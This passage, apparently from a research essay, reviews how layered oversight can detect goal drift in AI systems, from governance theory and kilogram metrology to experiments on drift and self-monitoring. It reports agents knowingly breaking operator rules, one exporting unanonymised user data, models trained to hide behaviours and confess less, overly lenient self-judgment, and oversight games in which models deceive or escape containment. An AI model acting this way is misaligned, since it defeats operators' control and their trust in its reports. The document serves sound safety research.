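| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Together the two have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, enough to meet every level of demand exactly. To do this alone, the supervisor would need six settings and a report precise enough to choose among them. If the report read only "normal" or "high", the supervisor would still use only two of the six settings. Similarly, a company board with wide legal powers and a red, amber and green dashboard has at most three usable responses to whatever the dashboard covers.

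For AI oversight, this implies that an authority that can only approve or ban a product can't steer its day-to-day behaviour. It needs more kinds of response and more detailed information, or it has to let lower layers handle most of the variation.

Chin and colleagues, who do apply Ashby's law to AI, point out that speed matters too. A powerful heating system is no use if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year. They also describe a tradeoff in giving actors discretion. A delivery company rarely gives its drivers unlimited freedom, because each extra choice is another way to depart from the company's goals. But rules that keep drivers in line also make them less able to cope with surprises. Gaining capacity often changes an actor's goals too, much as becoming richer changes what a person wants. If AI agents behave similarly, the freedom that lets an agent handle disturbances could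 itself cause drift.

Ashby's law assumes that a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A stop button breaks that assumption, because it halts the agent whatever was going wrong. Where a halt is acceptable, an upper layer that can only stop the agent can deal with any number of disturbances, provided it learns in time that something is wrong. The law is therefore a much stronger objection to upper layers that steer agents than to ones that only stop them.

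### Placing authority low

Subsidiarity began in Catholic social teaching and is now a principle of European Union law. Rost, drawing on the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal, gives two reasons for it. One is effectiveness, which favors placing authority at the lowest level that can exercise it well. The other is that communities benefit from governing themselves, even when a higher level would be more efficient. In practice, anyone who wants to move a decision upward has to show that the lower level can't handle it.

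American courts' use of programs such as COMPAS is an example of this in AI. As Rost describes it, no federal rule requires the tools, and each state decides whether to adopt, restrict or reject them. Several competing products are in use, so no single faulty one can compromise sentencing nationwide. But no body monitors the tools across states, and there is no standard way to report errors or share performance data. A fault that appeared a few times in each of twenty states could therefore be mistaken for unrelated local errors. Rost rates the arrangement adequate on both subsidiarity and resilience.

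An upper layer could fix much of this by collecting reports without taking over the decisions. The states would still choose their tools, and the national body would supply information that no single state can see.

The self-government argument applies to communities of people, so it supports letting a hospital decide how to use a diagnostic model on its own wards, but not letting the model decide. Only the argument from effectiveness extends to AI agents, and it can support giving authority to higher layers as easily as to lower ones, especially if the most capable layer is itself an AI system.

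### Overlapping authorities

Ostrom, an American political scientist, spent much of her career testing the belief that one large authority works better than several small ones. In the early 1970s she and her colleagues compared small suburban police departments around Indianapolis with the city's large force in similar neighbourhoods, and found that residents generally got better service from the small ones. Later work across many American cities found that larger departments did better at specialised services such as crime laboratories, but not at ordinary patrol. Ostrom called a system of many overlapping centres of authority *polycentric*.

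A parallel arrangement for AI would split oversight by function. A few well-equipped laboratories could test models for rare and dangerous abilities, while hospitals, banks and software teams reviewed everyday behaviour in their own settings. A user who distrusted one reviewer could turn to another.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described farmers who take turns drawing water from a shared canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next farmer is already waiting. Each watches the other because each has something to lose, so nobody has to pay a guard. For AI, this suggests that the people who suffer when the work is wrong should check it. Engineers who will be woken at night when a service fails have a better reason to examine an agent's code than reviewers paid by the number of files they approve.

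Two copies of the same AI model have no such conflict of interest unless somebody builds one in. Ostrom's successful cases also differ from a race among AI developers, because they involved groups of roughly 50 to 15,000 people who depended on a shared resource and expected to keep dealing with one another. And she saw a role for upper layers. One of her principles for large shared resources was that small organisations should nest inside larger ones, with each tier handling what the tier below could not.

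### Who detects drift in the top layer

If only a higher layer can detect drift, the chain of overseers must continue forever, end at a layer that nobody checks, or loop back so that some of the governed layers also check the top. Metrologists, who study measurement, faced this problem for more than a century because their highest reference was a piece of metal.

In 1889 an international conference defined the kilogram as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept in a vault near Paris. Laboratories traced their weights to this *international prototype* through a hierarchy of copies. *Kilogram*, a history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the cylinder's mass was always exactly 1 kg, even if it gained or lost material. Nobody could therefore express its drift in kilograms.

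The first signs that the prototype kilogram may have drifted came from objects ranked below it. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) reports that by about 1990 most of the official copies had gained around 50 micrograms relative to the prototype over 100 years, or 50 parts in a billion. Of 27 other prototypes in the same comparison, 22 had also become heavier relative to it. If each had independently been equally likely to gain or lose mass relative to the prototype, the chance of at least 22 gains would have been about 1 in 1,300.

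So something systematic had happened, but the weighings could not identify it, because a balance only compares two objects. If a copy is now 50 micrograms heavier relative to the prototype than before, the copy may have gained 50, the prototype may have lost 50, or the copy may have gained 30 while the prototype lost 20. A majority vote would not have settled the matter, because twenty-two apparent gains could come from a loss in the prototype or from dirt that collected on all the copies in the same way. Davis notes that nobody had found a plausible mechanism for either, and adds that all the cylinders might have been drifting together relative to the constants of nature.

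Under the official definition, only the copies had changed. A developer who treats its current policy as correct by definition would likewise attribute every growing gap between policy and behaviour to drift in its models, even if the policy had changed.

The prototype's predecessor had drifted too. Metrologists made the new cylinder to match a platinum kilogram from the 1790s, and only later found that the old one had lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years. They could detect the loss because the old kilogram was no longer the standard. In a BIPM history from the 1920s, Charles Édouard Guillaume extrapolated from the results so far that the kilogram would stay stable to 10 micrograms for 10,000 years. The first check of the national copies, which was reassuring, had compared them with an average of such copies while the prototype stayed in its vault.

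### Peers that wore down together

From 1992 the BIPM maintained the kilogram with a set of working standards, which it compared with one another while the prototype stayed locked away. In 2014 it took the prototype out. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reports that every working standard had lost mass, between 18 and 88 micrograms, and that the BIPM's version of the kilogram was off by 35 micrograms. Staff had noticed the standards drifting apart but had missed the drift they shared. The most heavily used standards had lost the most, which suggested wear.

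The same measurements showed that the long-term divergence between the prototype and its official copies had not continued. At the earlier rate, the copies would have gained about another 11 micrograms on the prototype since 1992, but they had changed by 1 microgram on average.

The prototype, the highest standard, exposed the error in the lower ones because it had spent the 22 years in a safe and avoided the wear, not because of its rank. The French Academy of Sciences owned another cylinder, No. 34, that had no special authority and had also gone unused. After cleaning, its mass was within 1 microgram of its previous value. If the BIPM had weighed its working standards against No. 34, it would have found nearly the same discrepancy, although it would have needed other evidence, such as the pattern of use, to tell which had changed.

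The BIPM did respond with a hierarchy. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) describes three levels of working standards, introduced in 2015. Some are used routinely, others less often, and a few only on exceptional occasions. The upper levels differ from the lower ones in how little they are exposed to the process that causes drift. An AI developer could similarly keep some test cases that it almost never uses and never trains on.

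### A constant that still needs peers

In Resolution 1, the General Conference on Weights and Measures, or CGPM (2018), replaced the cylinder with a constant of nature. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed numerical value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The prototype used to be exactly 1 kg by definition, but now its mass has to be measured, with an initial uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) says that if the value chosen for the constant turned out to be wrong, the prototype would turn out not to weigh exactly 1 kg.

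Even with a perfect reference, laboratories still have to measure against it. In its answer on compatibility, the BIPM says that laboratories claiming the smallest uncertainties will go on comparing results, because any of them can make a mistake or underestimate its own error. Their results did not agree well enough for each to work alone. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025), ten institutes took part in the latest comparison. Seven used balances that match a weight against an electromagnetic force, and three calculated the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from its atoms. Combined with two earlier rounds, their results led to a correction of 12 micrograms relative to the old prototype, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. To link the three rounds, BIPM staff had to assume that their platinum working standards, the same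 kind that had previously worn down, had stayed stable within some uncertainty.

The ten institutes have equal standing in determining what a kilogram weighs. Their agreement is informative because the silicon method and the balances can go wrong in different ways. Comparing their results can show that some laboratory is wrong, but the institutes need physics and knowledge of one another's methods to work out which one.

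AI overseers can make the same kind of comparisons, but they have no equivalent of the Planck constant, which is fixed by nature. People decide what an AI system ought to pursue, and they can change their minds for good reasons. If a regulator, a developer and an independent auditor found that their judgments of a model had diverged, they would still have to argue about who was right, and somebody with the standing to set the goal would have to decide.

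### Guarding the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed the same regress among people, where rules need enforcers who have interests of their own. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules that lead self-interested people to good collective results, and he took the title of his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from the Roman poet Juvenal.

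Adding guardians doesn't help if all of them are purely self-interested. The last in the chain faces no penalty, so he takes bribes. The one below him then has nothing to fear and takes them too, and the same happens at each level down. Hurwicz argued that the chain can end if people at some level intervene because of their own ethical standards. Everyone below them then has a reason to behave.

Such people don't have to be at the top. In AI governance they might be judges, journalists, or engineers who refuse to sign off on a release, though Hurwicz did not discuss these cases. They need access to evidence and protection from retaliation more than they need rank. A company that lets only its board see test results shuts out most of the people with whom the chain could end.

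Checks can also run in a circle. A regulator oversees developers, courts review the regulator, and voters can replace the politicians who write the law. Everyone in the circle answers to someone else, so no layer has to certify itself. But they may all miss the same problem, or agree to ignore each other's failings.

### Overseers with a common blind spot

The working standards show how serious a shared weakness can be, and AI overseers trained on similar data may have one too. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults. If half of each overseer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many, and adding more overseers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 5%. How often real models make the same errors has to be measured.

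Rost similarly argues that courts, auditors and elections usually fail separately, but if an AI system becomes too complex for people to understand, they all lose the ability to assess it at once. A polycentric system could then have many authorities but very little independent judgment.

This is a strong objection to relying on peers just because there are several of them, but a poor argument for giving upper layers more authority, because an upper layer with the same training or advisers as those peers has their blind spot too.

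### Harms that one body has to stop

Polycentric oversight has more trouble with harms that any single participant can cause for everyone. Suppose ten developers independently decide whether to release a model that would be catastrophic in public hands, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A single authority with the same 2% error rate and the power to stop all ten would reduce the risk to 2%. Giving each of the ten a veto over the others would reduce it much further if their errors were independent. But if each also had a 2% chance of wrongly vetoing a harmless model, together they would block about 18% of harmless models. The veto also works only if every developer has to obey it, which requires an authority over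 all of them.

Most of this is consistent with the sources that favor placing authority at lower levels. Subsidiarity permits moving a power upward when lower levels can't exercise it, and no single developer can stop the other nine. Ashby's law doesn't rule this out either, because stopping is one response to many disturbances. Hayek's argument still applies to deciding when to stop, because the first evidence of trouble will probably reach an engineer or a hospital before it reaches a ministry. The authority at the top therefore needs reports from people who can send them without permission from the layers in between.

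An authority that can stop everyone can also drift. It may grow used to the developers it supervises and fail to act, or it may use its emergency power for ever more ordinary purposes, a tendency Rost notes in the literature on states of emergency. Rost also requires that the body holding an override have the ability needed to use it. A time-limited power to halt, subject to court review, comes closer to meeting that requirement than a power to direct what every developer builds.

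## Evidence on whether AI systems notice changes in their own goals

If AI models could reliably report that their own goals had drifted, it would matter much less that the layers above them see too little. Defenders of the larger-frame view hold that models can't do this, and several experiments on language models provide relevant evidence.

To correct its own drift, a system has to notice that its goal has changed, judge that the change is wrong, and act on that judgment. Suppose a coding agent is meant to speed up a service without losing accuracy, but it starts deleting accuracy checks. It might not notice that it has stopped protecting accuracy. It might notice but conclude that speed matters more. Or it might conclude that it should stop, but carry on anyway. "Noticing" here means only that the model's output reliably reflects the change, whether or not the model is conscious.

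The experiments also differ in whether the model had a record of its original goal. In some, the original instructions stayed in its context, so it could have found the drift by rereading them. In others, researchers changed the model's weights and left it no copy of its old goal, which is closer to the situation the impossibility proofs describe.

### Drift with the instructions still in view

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first, gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no order to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall, compared with an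 undisturbed run, in the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents meant to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents meant to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. A blunter prompt telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal nearly eliminated the drift.

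In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the right investments after 64 steps of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling shares they should no longer hold than at buying the right new ones.

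At the end of the hardest runs, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and the answers largely matched the agents' conduct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. Drifted agents generally stated the goal they were pursuing, even though the right one was still in their instructions. The researchers did not ask whether the goal had changed, and an agent can describe its present goal correctly without noticing that it started with a different one.

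When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with equally long meaningless text, the agents drifted less, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If so, an agent's past behaviour becomes a second reference that competes with its instructions.

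Newer models do much better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models they tested, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had each model continue, for 10 more steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where the agent set the order of patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered, so recovery depends heavily on the task.

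*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the agent is working with. In "binding drift", the goal and the thing it refers to are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them. Restoring the goal fixes only commitment drift. The paper also criticises evaluations that count a task as done because the agent reported it done.

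Even with the goal in view, gradual drift can be hard to detect as it happens, because each action looks reasonable by itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason to train a separate steering agent that watches the working agent and intervenes. A check at the end can find the same drift, but only after the agent has done much of the work.

### Recognising the goal and failing to pursue it

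Menon and colleagues report that some models that inherited drift usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. These were the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out intermediate steps before they act. In one test, the agents had to return from cutting emissions to making profit, after GPT-4o mini had failed to do so. Most put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. A monitor that checked only the agents' stated goals would usually have missed this failure.

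Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held, but not when it omitted this.

Coding agents provide clearer cases of deliberate departure from instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming tasks in a row. One rule told the agent to rely on a stored login check, which was faster, instead of checking again before sensitive operations. Comments in the code gave reasons to check again. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule on the first task, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. A second model that read the transcripts classified the violations as explicitly planned.

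These agents were still aware of the rule. Many engineers would think they were right to break it, since following it meant skipping a security check, which is usually bad practice. But the agents replaced the operator's standard with another one without the authority to do so. Anyone who could edit the code could have written the comments that influenced them.

In a privacy test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from its instructions under pressure and exported user records without anonymising them. It openly described what it had done in its messages to the user. The agent didn't stop, but this kind of disclosure makes a violation easy for an overseer to find.

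In some runs without any pressure, agents increasingly broke a rule that favoured convenience over security, but the second model did not classify those violations as planned. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may just have failed to follow the instruction. Agents can therefore break the same rule because they fail to notice, judge differently or lack the skill, and each cause needs a different remedy.

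### Judging one's own work

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that when language models reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, the answers generally did not improve and sometimes got worse. Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected errors from an external source but missed identical errors in their own output.

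Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, examined what causes this leniency by keeping the action the same and changing only how they presented it. In one test, a model wrote a code patch and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct, either in the same response, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared as material from the user.

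The researchers measured how often the ratings ranked a randomly chosen patch that passed the software's tests above one that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 for those given in a later turn, and 0.89 for those given in the same response.

The bias appeared in all the models studied, though not in every setting, and raised the ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the model itself had leaked the document.

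The problem depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and starting a fresh conversation largely removed it. Stating in the prompt that the model had written the patch made little difference, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

This is evidence against the view that correction needs a larger frame. The model in the new conversation had the same weights and abilities, and less information about how the patch came about, but it judged better because it was separated from its own history. However, these tests concern single actions judged against a fixed scoring guide. If training had changed what the model counts as correct or risky, that change would also affect its judgment in a new conversation.

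Overseers can also overestimate a model's ability to judge itself if they test it on other models' work. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches in each of the two formats that had caused trouble.

### Describing a goal learned in training

A model whose weights have changed has no earlier instructions to reread, but it might still be able to describe its new behaviour. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to write insecure code or make risky choices. The examples never described the behaviour in words, but Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that the models could state the tendencies they had learned, without any examples in the prompt.

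Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when their behaviour does. They used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as aligned or misaligned.

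On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the repair. Across 15 model versions, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

But the self-ratings exaggerated the repair. In the trivia models, measured harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71, then fell only to 0.43 after the repair, less than halfway back. Self-ratings rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.14, more than four-fifths of the way back. The gap came from the two smaller models, while the full-sized one returned almost to its original behaviour. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early.

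The result also depends on what the bad training examples are about. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked 150 times which it resembled more. They also asked it 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

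| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Three models described themselves correctly, and three always chose the aligned description although they often gave harmful answers. These three also disowned their harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, where guessing would be right half the time, it picked correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% if it was harmful.

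This is the best evidence that models fail to notice a change in their goals, because these models had neither their old standard nor examples of their conduct to judge by. The accurate self-descriptions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model trained to behave like a malicious character might call itself misaligned because such a character would, without any access to its internal state. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the internal patterns linked to harmful behaviour were nearly independent of those linked to self-assessment in every model. Training could therefore change one set of patterns and leave the other mostly intact.

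The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. The three Qwen models that called themselves aligned still rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36, and Vaugrante and colleagues counted that as self-awareness. In both studies, the models' answers make the change obvious to anyone who has the original model's score, but the researchers made that comparison, and no model had to decide whether it had changed.

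Companies can easily keep a model's old answers to the same questions and use them as the missing reference. They would then have to find out how much harmless updates change the answers.

A misaligned model's self-descriptions can also misalign other models trained on them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that after misaligning training, models described themselves in ways inconsistent with the original models' self-descriptions. When the researchers trained an original GPT-4.1 on these changed descriptions, it became misaligned too, mostly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Descriptions from the unaltered model had no similar effect. A developer who collected self-reports to detect drift and then trained other models on them could therefore spread that drift.

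### Detecting an altered internal state

A model might also detect a change inside itself before the change affects its output. A language model processes text by computing large sets of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded patterns for concepts such as "dust" in Anthropic's Claude models, then added one while the model was answering a question. Lindsey had told the model that somebody might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word for the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order meant that the model could not have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own output.

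Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections in about 20% of trials under the best settings. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A report was therefore strong evidence of an injection. But if half of all trials contained an injection and the model detected 20% of them, the lack of a report would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

The model did worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. Real drift is more like this version of the test, because nobody tells the model what to look for.

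Later work has confirmed the effect and shown how fragile it is:

- *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but performance collapsed after small changes to the question. The model could still sort injections into four levels of strength with 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance.
- Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found moderate detection rates without false alarms for several prompts. When the prompt did not mention injections, both models they compared detected fewer of them and raised more false alarms.
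- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".
- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a document about introspection lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%, although it helped a Qwen model. The paper also cites an objection that models may be detecting anomalies in general, because they cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input.

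A general alarm would still be useful, since an overseer could investigate the cause. But an injected concept briefly disturbs an otherwise unchanged model, so the disturbance can be compared with the model's normal processing. When training changes a goal, the new weights produce both the behaviour and the processing that the model would treat as normal. None of these experiments shows that a model can detect that kind of change.

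Another of Lindsey's tests is more relevant to the argument about closed frames. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

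The model seems to check itself by comparing its output with its earlier internal state. This check stopped working when Lindsey altered that state to match the output. The proof by Li and colleagues concerns a more general form of this weakness.

### Training models to confess

A model that detects its own misconduct may still not report it. OpenAI researchers tried to address this by training models to write a separate confession after each answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this method missed few cases of misbehaviour. It also describes related work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted hidden goals, without being trained to do so.

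*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in extra weights that are switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't alter the main model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both jobs.

Honest reporting helps reveal drift only if the model still recognises a violation. Suppose training has gradually taught a coding agent that accuracy checks are optional. It could delete one and truthfully report that it broke no rule it regards as binding. If the prompt requesting the confession included the original rule, the agent would have an outside reference, but it might still misinterpret the rule.

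Training can also make models less likely to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. The models confessed less often after further training against admitting these behaviours. A low confession rate may therefore mean that a model has nothing to report, cannot detect the problem, or has learned not to mention it.

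### Drift through imperfect selection

Developers often respond to a bad test result by changing the training and trying again. In November 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed that this process could produce misaligned systems. They hypothesize that AI systems vary randomly as developers modify them, and that developers select the ones that look well behaved. Because the selection is imperfect, systems would gradually move towards kinds of misalignment that the developers' detectors miss, even if no system or developer intended it.

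A simple calculation shows how the process could work. Suppose each update to a model has a 10% chance of introducing a lasting flaw, and the developer's tests catch 80% of flaws, after which the developer undoes the update. Each update then has a 2% chance of leaving an undetected flaw. After 50 updates, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

This assumes that a test which misses a flaw once will always miss it. If the tests instead had a fresh 80% chance of catching each remaining flaw after every update, old flaws would soon disappear, and the chance of one being present at any time would be about 2.5%. The hypothesis therefore depends on the tests consistently missing the same flaws, not just on their being imperfect. New kinds of test would help much more than repeating the old ones.

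Such a blind spot can make screening by self-report counterproductive. A developer who asked the six Qwen models which description they resembled, and rejected the three that called themselves misaligned, would keep three that called themselves aligned but often gave harmful answers. The developer would also lose the models whose self-reports were most useful.

This supports only part of the hypothesis, because the researchers made all six models harmful on purpose. It does not show that ordinary updates introduce flaws at random, or that the flaws persist. Developers who retrain each version towards the same written standard may correct old flaws by accident. Users may also report flaws that affect everyday work, even when every test misses them. The hypothesis is more worrying for rare behaviour, for example in situations that neither testers nor ordinary users encounter.

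Self-monitoring could slow this process if models detected flaws that tests miss, but only if developers did not then select for models that report fewer flaws. Each new version also starts with no memory of its predecessor's goals unless someone gives it a record of them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Some current models describe behaviour that they learned from examples, some detect artificial changes to their activations, and many identify the right goal when it is still in their instructions. This evidence does not support the claim that models cannot notice any change in their goals. It supports self-certification even less, because these abilities vary with the model, the wording of the question and the kind of change. The newest models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting changes or at concealing what they detect.

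Several agents identified the right goal but failed to pursue it, and others knowingly broke a rule, so failing to notice is often not the main problem. More information would not have helped these agents much, but limiting what they could do might have.

None of these experiments gradually changed a goal in a model's weights and directly asked the model whether its goal had changed. Researchers could do this by training a coding model to put accuracy first, then shifting its priority towards speed over 20 small rounds of further training. They would measure its behaviour after each round to track how far the goal had moved. A control group would have 20 rounds of training that did not change the goal. If drifted models reported a change 20% of the time and control models 5% of the time, about 75 independently trained models in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically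 significant difference.

After each round, the researchers would ask every model in separate conversations whether its goal had changed since the start. In the first, the model would have nothing to compare itself with. In the second, it would have a copy of the original standard and some of its original answers. In the third, the researchers would secretly alter the copy to match the new goal, to test whether the model relied on the copy alone. They would also ask whether any change was acceptable and let the model pause and request a review, to test its judgment and its actions separately.

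The researchers would then ask two other judges, an unchanged version of the same model and a more capable one, to compare a sample of the drifted model's work with the original standard. The results would distinguish between the main positions.

| Drifted model alone | Drifted model with the original standard | Unchanged version with the same material | More capable model with the same material | What the result would support |
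|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the change | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Some reliance on self-monitoring |
| Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | A protected copy of the standard, without a higher layer |
| Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | An independent judge of equal ability |
| Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | A judge with a larger frame, in the sense of greater capability |

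A model might detect an abrupt change of goal but miss the same change spread over 20 rounds, as the simulated robots did with distorted sensor readings. Researchers could test this by training another group to the same final goal in a single round.

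## Evidence on whether overseers catch what lower layers miss

A layer that can't reliably detect its own drift needs another layer to detect it. But an overseer with more information and authority than the layer it checks can still miss the fault. For example, an engineer may receive a coding agent's log and never read the line recording that the agent deleted a validation step. The case for correction from a larger frame therefore depends on how many faults overseers catch in practice. Most of the evidence comes from games, tests and laboratory tasks.

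### Weaker overseers and stronger models

Developers hope to use AI models they trust to oversee newer and more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder this becomes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent:

- In a coding game, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer inspects the code.
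- In a debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and the overseer picks one.
- In Mafia, a party game, five players try to identify the secret killer among them.
- In an escape game, a model tries to break out of a fictional AI company while the overseer tries to contain it.

The researchers gave each model an Elo score, the rating that chess players use. An overseer with score $E_G$ beats an opponent with score $E_H$ with probability

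$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also had a general score from a public ranking of chatbots, so the researchers could work out how much a lead in general ability helped in each game.

When the opponent's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is close to chance, since an overseer who picked answers at random would be right half the time. The estimates fall further against stronger opponents.

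In the coding game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. More capable opponents were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they did not hide their flaws any better, so some of the overseers' difficulty came from their opponents' ordinary programming skill. In debate and the escape game, general ability helped the overseer and made little difference to the opponent.

These estimates already include the best possible use of intermediate overseers. To cross a wide capability gap in small steps, a trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies the formula to a target 600 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both overseer and target.

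| Number of steps | If an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 10 times in 11 | If an overseer beats an equally capable opponent half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |

Stacking layers of oversight nearly doubles the chance of success when the task favours the overseer, and reduces it when the task doesn't. Extra layers are therefore a poor remedy when cheating is as easy as checking. Redesigning the task first would be better, for example by making the agent submit work in a form that a program can test.

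The researchers instructed the models to deceive, and a misaligned model may behave differently. Most of the hidden flaws were simpler than real attacks. The formula also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in a real chain, errors at one step could make later errors more or less likely. There is little experience to check this against. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

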